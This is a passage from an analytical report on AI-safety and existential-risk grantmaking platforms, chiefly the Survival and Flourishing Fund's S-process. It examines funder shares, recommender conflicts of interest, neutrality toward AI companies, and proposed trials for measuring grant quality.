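| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
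| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |

Like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SecureDNA and the research organisation PIBBSS got nearly all their money from one track. Of the 25 grants above $500,000, ten drew at least nine-tenths of their money from a single track. Thirty of the 88 grants drew on only one track, though most of these were small and they totalled only about $4.5 million. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grants, and those 57 were worth about $16.8 million, almost half of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended.

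The Synthetic Mean Recommender had only about a tenth of the money to direct, so it reached only the projects at the top of the average ranking. With the whole budget, it would have gone much further down the list and might have funded many of the 57. Its results therefore don't show that averaging would have eliminated half of the field's grants.

A zero from one track doesn't show that its recommenders disliked a group. Once the Freedom Track had directed $1 million to PIBBSS, other recommenders who thought well of the group had less reason to add to it, and their zeros would look the same as those of people who thought it worthless. We could distinguish these cases using the recommenders' first, private curves, but the announcement lists only the final dollar amounts.

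The round also shows how unevenly a pool can divide influence. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed 41% of the total, about $4.7 million each, while the six on the Main Track averaged $2.5 million and the three on the Fairness Track $0.6 million.

Manifund reports that in 2026 the Freedom Track directed $31.22 million of the main round's $63.13 million, or 49%, against an expected $2 to 4 million. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's share rose from 10% to 16%, while the Main Track's fell from 44% to 21%. So both the average view and the most trusted track gained influence, at the expense of the largest group of recommenders in the 2025 round.

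## Can a shared platform be neutral, and do funders stay?

The tracks' shares followed the trust that funders placed in individual recommenders, and until 2026 nearly all of the money came from one funder, Tallinn. A platform like that may suit him very well without being neutral. The word covers several promises, and different design choices decide whether a platform keeps each one:

- Neutrality towards funders means that each funder's money follows that funder's own judgement, and that nobody's priorities get extra weight. It depends on who picks the reviewers and who pays the running costs.
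- Neutrality towards applicants means that reviewers have nothing to gain from who wins. It depends on who the reviewers are and when they have to stand aside.
- Neutrality towards theories of what reduces risk means that a project can win without fitting one account of how a catastrophe would happen. It depends on who writes the priorities and whether reviewers can block what they disagree with.
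- Neutrality towards AI companies means that their critics have the same chance as groups that work with them. It depends on where the funders' wealth comes from and who has the last word on a grant.

### Who paid for each round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the source of almost every grant it has recommended, so anyone can add up what each funder paid. The table gives these totals in millions of dollars, using recommended amounts for 2026.

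| Round | Tallinn | The fund's own account | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1.09 | 0.92 | None |
| Early 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | Jed McCaleb 0.25 |
| Late 2020 | 2.71 | 0.65 | Jed McCaleb 0.25 |
| Early 2021 | 9.51 | None | Jed McCaleb 0.24 |
| Late 2021 | 8.86 | None | Jed McCaleb 0.25; Casey and Family Foundation 0.50 |
| Early 2022 | 8.06 | None | None |
| Late 2022 | 10.00 | None | None |
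| Early 2023 | Up to 21.00 | None | Future of Life Institute, amount not listed |
| Late 2023 | 19.74, including 9.62 through Lightspeed Grants | None | Future of Life Institute 1.55 |
| 2024 | 19.86 | None | None |
| 2025 | 34.92 | None | None |
| 2026 main round | 34.10 | None | Dustin Moskovitz 29.03 |

The fund's own account was not really a second funder, since its money had also come from Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was more clearly an outside funder, although it had received $510,000 through the two rounds of 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names the institute as a funder of that round, but the fund's list of grants credits every grant to Tallinn.

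From late 2019 to 2025, the rounds paid out about $142 million. Outside funders gave about $3 million (2%) of that, plus whatever the institute paid in early 2023. Moskovitz's $29 million is nearly ten times those earlier gifts combined.

The early rounds therefore show how a platform works with one dominant funder, and only the 2026 round shows how it works with two funders of similar size. Even then, *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* names Tallinn as the only funder and gives his guidance on priorities. Applicants wrote their proposals with that guidance, and Moskovitz then paid for nearly half of the main round. In 2023, by contrast, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute each provided a statement of priorities, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023).

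Running costs also tie the fund to Tallinn. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate company, develops the software, and in 2024 it advertised for an engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. The company has also paid out Tallinn's grants to for-profit groups, so it works more closely with him than with any other funder. Lightcone Commons charges every donor the same percentage, which makes its operator less dependent on one person. But the operator earns nothing when a donor keeps the money, so it has a reason to favour giving now over waiting.

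### Why funders left

None of the announcements says why a funder stopped taking part, but the grant lists show how each one had used the platform.

McCaleb gave about $250,000 in each of four rounds. The rounds grew fivefold in that time, so his share fell from 14% to less than 3%. He was also a recommender in early 2020, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). His money went to ten groups in that round but to only one research collaboration in late 2021. The Casey and Family Foundation took part only in that last round, and its whole $500,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

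McCaleb made 23 grants through the fund, and 22 of them went to groups that Tallinn was funding in the same round. The exception was $10,000 for the Future of Humanity Foundation. This could be seen as cost-sharing working as intended, since both donors liked the same groups. But the overlap also means that McCaleb's money probably changed little.

In early 2021, for example, McCaleb gave $82,000 to AI Impacts, a research group, and Tallinn gave it $221,000. Suppose the recommenders thought the group could use about $300,000. If McCaleb hadn't contributed, they would have used Tallinn's money to fill the gap. His grant would therefore have left them up to $82,000 of Tallinn's money for the next project on their lists, which McCaleb would in effect have been paying for. This is called funging, and a small funder who shares reviewers with a much larger one can hardly avoid it.

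Such a funder can do better outside the platform. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published lists of projects since 2024, and the funder can pick from them the projects that Tallinn's money did not reach. The lists help applicants, but they also remove a reason for small donors to join.

The Future of Life Institute's money may have had a more distinct effect. In late 2023 the institute made four grants, all to groups working on AI policy or forecasting. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) shows that Tallinn gave slightly more than the institute to two of them, AI Impacts and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counting Speculation Grants and money through Lightspeed Grants. But he gave the Oxford China Policy Lab only about $14,000, while the institute gave it $252,000, and he gave the Future Society $11,000, while the institute gave it $365,000. He may have given these two groups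 little because the institute was covering them. By 2024 the institute was no longer a funder.

There is only weak evidence that McCaleb had outgrown a shared platform, although his own foundation, the Navigation Fund, might suggest it. His contributions never grew while he was a member, and the $20 million a year that the Navigation Fund announced for AI safety seems never to have arrived. He may have outgrown the platform in the sense of wanting a staff and a wider set of causes, but that didn't lead to more money for this field. The steep fall in crypto prices in 2022, just after his last round, could also explain his exit.

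Moskovitz joined the fund even though he already had access to the largest grantmaking staff in the field, so at least some large donors have a use for shared platforms. Whether he stays will be clearer after the next main round. His departure would matter more than any earlier one because the fund would lose nearly half of its money.

### Conflicts of interest

A small field has few experts who don't also work for an applicant. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders who recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest can still answer questions about the applicant but cannot direct money to it.

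The 2025 round tested this rule. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were two of the six Main Track recommenders. MIRI's recommended total was $1,607,000, about thirty times the $54,000 it was awarded in 2024. The three Freedom Track recommenders recommended nearly all of it, and the Main Track only $46,000.

These amounts are what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stood aside. Main Track recommenders directed about $2.5 million each on average, so the two could have funded MIRI's whole grant with plenty left over. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement does not record who stood aside, so the amounts don't prove that anyone applied the rule.

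The thirtyfold increase also has an innocent explanation. The Freedom Track was already the only source of MIRI's money in 2024, and it directed four times as much in total in 2025. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were recommenders on the track in both years. Most of the increase was also conditional. MIRI already had $215,000 from a Speculation Grant, and the other $1,392,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar.

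Recused recommenders still have some influence. They can make the case for their employer when others ask about it. Their other funding choices also affect how much money their colleagues have left. If Bourgon or Soares funded a group that the Freedom Track also liked, that track's recommenders had more to spend on MIRI. Recusal rules can't prevent this, because each allocation in the S-process changes the value of the next one.

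Groups connected to an applicant are another gap. The Eisenstat Research Program, a separate project, was awarded $593,000 in the same round, including $251,000 from the Main Track. MIRI was to receive half the money on the programme's behalf. It isn't clear whether the rule covers a charity that only handles another group's money, or whether the two MIRI leaders scored the programme.

Conflicts like these go back to the first rounds. Habryka was a recommender in all five rounds from late 2019 to late 2021. In three of them, the recommenders backed LessWrong or Lightcone Infrastructure, which he ran, with a total of $2.37 million, or 9% of everything the five rounds paid out. He isn't among the named recommenders since then, but his group has been awarded about $8.65 million in the seven later rounds, or 5% of what they paid out. It evidently could win money without him as a recommender.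 Its smaller share could mean that his presence had helped, but the later rounds were also much larger and had more applicants.

Mowshowitz's case is smaller. In 2024 he sat on the Freedom Track, which directed $33,000 to the Balsa Policy Institute, an organization he founded. The institute received no other money in the round. Two other recommenders on the track could have made the grant without him.

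A reviewer can also depend on a funder for money. In 2024 Tallinn gave Mowshowitz $200,000 as an unconditional gift, outside the round. The gift doesn't seem to have made him cautious, since he has criticised the S-process in more detail than anyone else. But a funder could use such gifts to buy flattering advice, so a platform with several funders would need a rule about them.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, as did six of the twelve in 2024. Anonymity helps recommenders judge their colleagues' work honestly, but it also hides where the recommenders work. The fund could keep the names secret and still mark each grant on which a recommender recused themselves. It already marks grants that a recommender publicly objects to.

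### Who decides which theories count

Funders' priorities "play a guiding role" at the fund, but recommenders may support projects outside them. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, nearly $3 million went that year to subjects other than AI and biosecurity, such as fertility, longevity and mathematics. A group that thinks AI is a minor risk can therefore win a grant, but it competes for a small part of the money.

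A platform can also exclude a theory by letting its opponents block grants, a practice the Survival and Flourishing Fund has moved away from. Its recommenders voted to remove their veto over the public list in early 2020, but the veto was back for the next two rounds, according to *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). It was gone again by late 2021.

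Since 2022, a recommender who objects to a grant can only mark it with an asterisk. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) marks one grant this way, $100,000 for the Earth Law Center. The fund marked one more in 2024 and two in 2025. The largest was $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. At least two of the twelve recommenders objected to it, but it still got $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so the group's average opinion of it was high. Under the old veto, one objector could have removed it from the list.

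The 2026 round suggests that the choice of reviewers can matter more than the source of the money. Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure and several Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation, and Coefficient had judged most work on agent foundations too weak to support. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz's money went to all of these:

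| Group | Moskovitz's share in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $3,011,000 |
| Dovetail (agent foundations) | $1,000,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $785,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network | $166,000 |

The four grants add up to about $5 million, a sixth of what Moskovitz gave. He could change the amounts at the end, and he kept these groups. Good Ventures had by then become more open to some right-of-centre policy work, so his views may have shifted as well. Still, his usual advisers would probably not have put $1 million into agent foundations, as recommenders with a different background did.

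Each funder makes the final decision about their own money. In late 2023 the S-process recommended $223,000 for the research group of Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who also heads the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million. None of the institute's money went to the group, but an applicant with a similar project and no connection to Tallinn could not have received the same treatment.

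A larger exception is the Initiative Committee, which the fund set up in 2024 to make grants without applications. The fund's list shows more than $16 million from Tallinn through the committee that year, including $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, compared with $19.86 million in the main round. Tallinn is entitled to spend his money however he likes, but the neutrality that the S-process offers applicants covered only a little over half of the money the fund handled in 2024.

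### Money from AI companies

No AI company pays into the Survival and Flourishing Fund, unlike the AI Safety Fund, which the companies' own industry body now manages, and the government-run Alignment Project. But both funders of the 2026 round, Tallinn and Moskovitz, own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if grants to campaigns for strict regulation lowered the value of AI companies.

Their record doesn't suggest this holds them back. In 2026 the two men together gave $1.5 million, including $480,000 from Moskovitz, to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The largest grant of the 2024 round was $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws.

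Survival and Flourishing Corp, which operates the platform, isn't neutral about what AI companies should do. It is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI labs check each other's security under independent supervision. Tallinn is giving at least $5 million, and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. The company doesn't choose the platform's grants, though, so the prize is better evidence of the company's views than of bias in the grant rounds.

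Critics worry more about the staff of AI companies, who may favour technical research over advocacy and will soon have far more to give than Tallinn has given so far. These staff believe in their employers' work, and they may also face social pressure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each funder's name beside each grant, and an engineer might not want colleagues to see a gift to PauseAI.

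One reply is that wealth from AI doesn't by itself make people favour research. Tallinn's grants are only partly convincing evidence for this, because he invested in Anthropic but doesn't work there, and he wanted restrictions on AI long before his shares were worth much. Another reply is that new donors can delegate to recommenders with other views, as Moskovitz did, but a donor who thinks advocacy is harmful will not choose such recommenders.

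Established funders could also make up the difference. Suppose they give $40 million a year to research and $20 million to advocacy, and want to keep that two-to-one split for the whole field. If AI company staff then give $30 million, all of it to research, the established funders can move $10 million of their own giving from research to advocacy. The field's totals become $60 million for research and $30 million for advocacy, which keeps the split. A shared platform makes this easier because everyone can see where the new money is going before the round closes.

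This adjustment reaches its limit once the newcomers bring more than $120 million, twice what the established funders have, because those funders will then have moved all of their money into advocacy. The staff and founders of Anthropic have pledged enough shares to pass that ratio if even a small part of the value went to AI safety each year. Some established funders would reach their limit much earlier. Good Ventures, for example, cannot pay for lobbying from its foundation. If critics are right about what the new donors want, advocacy groups will need at least some of those donors to disagree with their colleagues.

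## Do shared platforms lead to better grants?

A shared platform is worth its fees only if donors choose better grants with it than they would alone. If it moves money from research to advocacy, for example, that helps only when some advocacy projects are worth funding. Grant quality means how much good a set of grants does per dollar, compared with what the same money would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe this for existential risk, so funders use rougher measures, each of which misses something important.

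### How to judge a grant

Reviewers' scores are the easiest measure of grant quality to get because funders already have them. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years and later rose to 2.9. If the managers scored as before, the fund was by then rejecting projects it would once have funded. But scores reflect only what reviewers expect, so a platform whose grants score highly may have found better projects or may have generous reviewers.

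Results are closer to what funders want to know, but measuring them requires a judgement about what counts as success. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for a campaign to bring approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, to Seattle's primaries. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, and three of its members said they hoped neither reform would pass. The rival narrowly won, and Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, could not say whether the grant had succeeded.

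Existential risk makes the problem worse. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers may only appear in the future, which leaves funders with little feedback on what works. Suppose the whole field's work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. In 99 cases out of 100, the outcome would be the same without that work, and nobody could tell whether theirs was the one case where the work prevented a catastrophe.

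Evaluators therefore judge milestones, such as a paper, a new organisation or a law. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe a method they were testing on proposals for new research organisations. Before the grant, reviewers estimate the chance that a project will reach each milestone and the value of reaching it. After the project ends, a panel of experts scores what happened, so reviewers learn how accurate their estimates were. The value scale runs from 1 to 10, and each extra point means twice the impact, because a few projects in science matter far more than the rest.

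Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones gives the results a baseline. Coefficient Giving cites a figure from MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and people that good might have entered the field anyway. If 60% of the applicants who just missed a place also worked in the field, the programme would account for only about 20 of the 80 percentage points.

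Winners may do better than rejected applicants because the funder picked well or because the money helped. Comparing applicants who scored just above the threshold with those just below it, say 3.0 and 2.8, mostly shows the effect of the money, since the reviewers thought the two groups almost equally good. To test how well a funder picks, an evaluator has to find rejected applicants who got money elsewhere and see whether they did as well as the winners.

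The last measure accounts for what other funders would have done. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone worth 100 units with a grant and a 45% chance without it. The grant is worth 15 units, not 60. Wu and Dworkin call this difference the "but for" effect. In their pilot, they assumed that projects had no chance without the grant, which is reasonable for work that nobody else pays for but would be badly wrong for a group with five interested funders.

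Evaluators have to guess at this number, and their guesses can be disappointing. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later money without Manifund's early grants. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus was fairly sure that the public record of who had backed the team helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others to support it. If he is right, this information influenced other funders' choices, but that doesn't show the choices were better.

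### Looking back at old grants

Few people have gone back to see how grants in this field turned out. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outside researcher, rated 23 grants worth $803,650 in total from two of the fund's early rounds, at least two years after the money went out.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
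| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. If every project in the last row had also gone well, the share of grants would be 74%. Even if the 23 grants were a random sample of the fund's work, a sample this small would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 29 to 67%. Sempere put the rate at 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a funder that makes risky grants.

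Sempere based the ratings on quick searches and his own judgement. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. When he asked some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that they had unpublished or hard-to-find work. Whether a grant counted as a success also depended on what people had expected of it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000, and his next nine videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected but noted that what matters is whether the viewers become researchers or donors, or otherwise change society.

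Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better, a result that could help reviewers. Sempere showed the ratings of individual grants to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them useful. Sempere did not publish the ratings for fear of hurting people who had taken honest risks. A platform that published its reviewers' track records would face the same difficulty, since each bad prediction concerns somebody's failed project.

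Alexander's review covers about $3 million he gave out in two rounds. It relies on the grantees' own reports, and many had not replied. Lacking a better measure, he valued the start-ups he had funded at about $50 million. An early investor might own 5% of them, or $2.5 million. Start-ups made up about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they would be worth $10 million. That is about three times the programme's total cost, but much of the $50 million came from one company, and Alexander offered the calculation only as a sanity check.

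His other findings are more relevant to choosing grants. People with impressive credentials usually did better than promising amateurs, which disappointed him. When he had worried that a project was a cool idea with no clear route to results, he was nearly always right. Advocacy groups looked the most successful, though he suspected that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that seemed excellent but might be doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

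Alexander also admitted that he had missed years of work by a project he had funded, which had by then finished checking eleven psychology papers. Funders who shared a record of results would make this mistake less often. A platform could provide this modest benefit without anyone having to decide what counts as success.

### How well funders predict

The largest body of data comes from Coefficient Giving, whose staff write forecasts into their grant proposals. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) gives the example of a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022, Coefficient Giving's staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had marked 743 as true or false.

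The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Coefficient's staff scored 0.217, about the same as someone who always says 68% and is right 68% of the time. The staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain. Events they thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts.

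Investigators usually scored their own forecasts, most of which had taken only seconds or minutes to make. The forecasts also concern hiring, publications and renewals, all of which a group can achieve without making a catastrophe less likely. Still, the data show that full-time grantmakers who know an applicant well can predict its next few years a little better than chance. Recommenders on a platform could forecast the same milestones for the same applicants, and anyone could compare the two sets of scores after two years, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has tried this.

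GiveWell ran a similar check on its global health grants, using 198 forecasts that had come due out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. It called its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot to learn about forecasting. Global health also gives funders a common benchmark. Coefficient once reviewed its grants in areas such as criminal justice, immigration and scientific research, and concluded that many of them risked doing less good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities. Funders of AI safety have no such benchmark, so they can't easily tell when a whole programme falls short.

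### Evaluations of the funders themselves

An evaluator can look at how a funder makes grants instead of judging each grant. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers six organisations. The staff spent about ten researcher-days on each, much of it on planning and correspondence. They recommended both of the existential-risk funds they examined, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. They found that the Long-Term Future Fund had good applicants and a sound basic process, but criticised its slow replies and thin records of its reasons for making grants.

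Townsend (2023) reports in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that the evaluators had at least partial access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and to some private information on the fund's own grants. They saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they could say little about the good projects it might be missing. They could check Longview's forecasts against public information for one older grant, and the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. Townsend disclosed that the evaluators had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports.

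The evaluators thought that Longview's process needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but Townsend did not conclude that its grants were better. The evaluators found no sound reason to prefer either fund, so Giving What We Can split its own money equally between them. In animal welfare, the same team found one fund slightly better than another in a similar amount of time. An evaluation like this can identify a badly run funder, but it could not rank two decent ones working on existential risk. Comparing platforms with separate funders would need at least enough precision to do that.

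Giving What We Can last examined both funds in 2023 and planned to look at them again after its 2025 round, but both were closing by late 2026. It decided that it could not apply its verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and no record yet. Evaluations take years to build up, and funders in this field seem to change faster than that.

### What the platforms have not published

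No published study compares the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees with the applicants it rejected, and no one has compared grants made through a shared platform with grants that similar donors made alone. The case that platforms improve grant quality therefore rests on arguments, users' experience, and a few success stories.

The fund has most of what it needs for a first comparison. In 2026 recommenders considered more than 200 applications and the fund made 115 grants, which leaves at least 85 rejected applicants to follow up. Older rounds would be better, since their projects have had time to succeed or fail. The fund could also ask whether projects with one enthusiastic backer did better than projects that many recommenders liked, but a single round has too few grants to answer that. Even if judges rated every grant's quality perfectly, comparing the 57 grants that got nothing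 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2025 with the other 31 would reliably detect only a large difference in quality, about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

Funders elsewhere lack good evidence too. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note in *Designing Scientific Grants* that economists have studied grants much less than patents and prizes. They distinguish two problems. Applicants know things about their proposals that funders don't, so funders review proposals beforehand. Funders also can't see how hard grantees work after receiving the money, so they judge results when grantees apply again.

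Shared platforms might get more good out of the same projects, even without picking better ones, though they rarely advertise this benefit. When five funders give separately, a grantee who disappoints one can apply to the other four, who may not know. On a platform that keeps records of results, all five would know, so grantees would have a stronger reason to do what they promised. But this is a prediction from theory, and shared records could backfire if grantees avoided risky work or overstated their results to protect their reputations.

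### Evidence from further away

Researchers have also studied pooled and scattered funding outside this field. The consultancy Bridgespan has surveyed funder collaboratives, but such surveys mostly reach people who run or fund the collaboratives and so have reasons to think well of them. Evaluators of multi-donor trust funds, in which governments pool their aid, seldom have a fair set of separately funded projects for comparison, because donors do not choose at random which projects to pool.

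Research on fragmented aid, where many donors each give a little, has better data. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, compared countries over about two decades and found that government administration tended to get worse where many donors each supplied a small share of the aid. They attributed this to donors hiring a government's best administrators to run their own projects, since a donor with a small share loses little when the country's other projects suffer.

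Something similar could happen in AI safety, because a funder that hires an experienced researcher as a grantmaker takes that person away from research. But the study shows only a correlation, and badly run countries may also attract more scattered aid. It measures what happens to recipients and does not show whether donors chose good projects. Merging funders might help as much as a platform or more, since funders on a platform can still each hire their own staff.

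The strongest evidence about how donors respond to each other comes from fundraising experiments, which assign people to groups at random. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List wrote to over 50,000 previous donors to a nonprofit. Some letters offered to match any gift. Offering a match raised the money per letter by 19% and the chance of a gift by 22%. It made no difference whether the match was $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar given.

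The result is relevant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges. These can double a group's score from 5 to 10 because the software counts every matched dollar as new. But if matching raises donations by 19%, a group that collects $100,000 with the match would have collected about $84,000 without it. Only about $16,000 is new, so the score should rise to about 5.8.

That number may not apply to large donors, since it varied widely even among small ones. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* that the match raised the money per letter by 55% in states that voted for George Bush in 2004 and had little effect in the others. Donors with $100,000 or more to give, many of whom work at the same few companies, could differ from both groups.

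In a later experiment, *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, Karlan and List found that a match from the Gates Foundation raised more for an international development charity than a match from an anonymous donor. The effect was strongest among people who had given to other poverty charities that the foundation supports. Karlan and List's preferred explanation is that donors took the name as a sign of quality, though they could not rule out other explanations. According to J-PAL, about 0.5% of people gave after a letter that mentioned no match, and the letter naming the foundation raised this by 80%, to about 0.9%. The average gift stayed the same.

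For existential risk, these results suggest that a respected name on a public review can influence how other people give, especially when they know little about the field. The experiments measured how much people gave, but whether the average grant gets better depends on what those donors would have funded otherwise, which neither experiment measured.

### A trial that could be run

A shared platform could test this on its own users. Lightcone Commons would suit such a test because its funders can already read most of the evaluations. It would show the evaluations to a random half of the funders and only the applications to the rest. Those without evaluations could not see what anyone else planned to give until they had locked in their own amounts, because other people's choices would reveal the reviewers' opinions.

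Two years later, judges who took no part in the round would score every funded project on how valuable its results were and how likely the same results would have been without the grant. They would use the original application and a short account of what had happened since. They would not know who had funded a project or whether those donors had seen the reviews.

The number of grants the trial needs depends on how much the judges disagree. Suppose that two judges' scores correlate at 0.3, as in the American science reviews described earlier. Averaging one, three or five judges then gives a reliability *r* of 0.30, 0.56 or 0.68, where 1 would mean no noise. Suppose also that each donor makes ten grants and that the quality of grants from the same donor correlates at 0.1. With the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the trial needs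 about 60/(*r* × *d*²) grants, where *d* is the difference in true quality it should detect, in standard deviations. The table gives rounded totals, with the number of donors in brackets.

| True difference in quality | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,970 (497) | 2,650 (265) | 2,190 (219) |
| 0.3 | 2,210 (221) | 1,180 (118) | 970 (97) |
| 0.5 | 800 (80) | 420 (42) | 350 (35) |

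A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would lift an average grant to the 62nd percentile. The trial would need 118 donors to detect that difference with three judges. No platform in this field is known to have that many, and Coefficient was advising just over 20 AI safety donors in late 2025.

The trial can be much smaller if each donor takes part twice. Half the donors see the reviews in the first round and the other half in the second, so the judges can compare each donor's choices with and without them. With three judges, the trial would need about 560 grants from 56 donors to detect a difference of 0.3, and about 200 grants from 20 donors to detect 0.5. Donors might remember a reviewer's opinion of a group that applies again, which would make the difference between the rounds look smaller than it should.

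Average scores can also mislead. On Wu and Dworkin's scale, each point doubles the impact. Suppose one donor funds ten projects that all score 5, and another funds one project that scores 10 and nine that score 1. The first donor's average is 5 and the second's is 1.9, but the second donor has done about three times as much good, because the project that scored 10 has more impact than the first donor's ten projects combined. The organisers should therefore compare total impact as well as average scores. They would need many more grants to measure the total well, because it depends on a handful of projects.

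Following up the rejected applicants would instead test whether the money made a difference. The simplest method is a lottery among applications close to the threshold, which reviewers can hardly tell apart. Carnehl and colleagues discuss partial lotteries of this kind, though mainly for their effect on applicants' incentives. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers were still working on their projects two years later, about 95 applicants in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

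One busy fund could manage that alone. According to Bergal, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted half of the applications that got past its first screening and paid 327 grants in 16 months, so about 650 got past it. If a quarter of those were close enough to the threshold for a lottery, the fund would have had about 160 cases in that time. Rejected applicants have little reason to answer questions two years later, so the fund would probably have to pay them. One proposal is to automatically send everyone a form that shows what they wrote in their application and asks what happened, then check a random sample of the answers.

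A trial of this size would be too small to show whether shared reviews reduce the share of harmful grants. Cutting that share from 5% to 2% would be a large improvement, but the organisers would need nearly 600 grants in each half of the trial to detect it, even if the judges never made a mistake. Two years may also be too short to know whether a grant did harm.

The cost of having judges evaluate the grants should not be an obstacle. If three judges each spent two hours on each of 200 grants at $100 an hour, they would cost $120,000. If the grants averaged $50,000, that would be 1.2% of the $10 million donated, less than half the percentage Lightcone Commons charges to run its platform.
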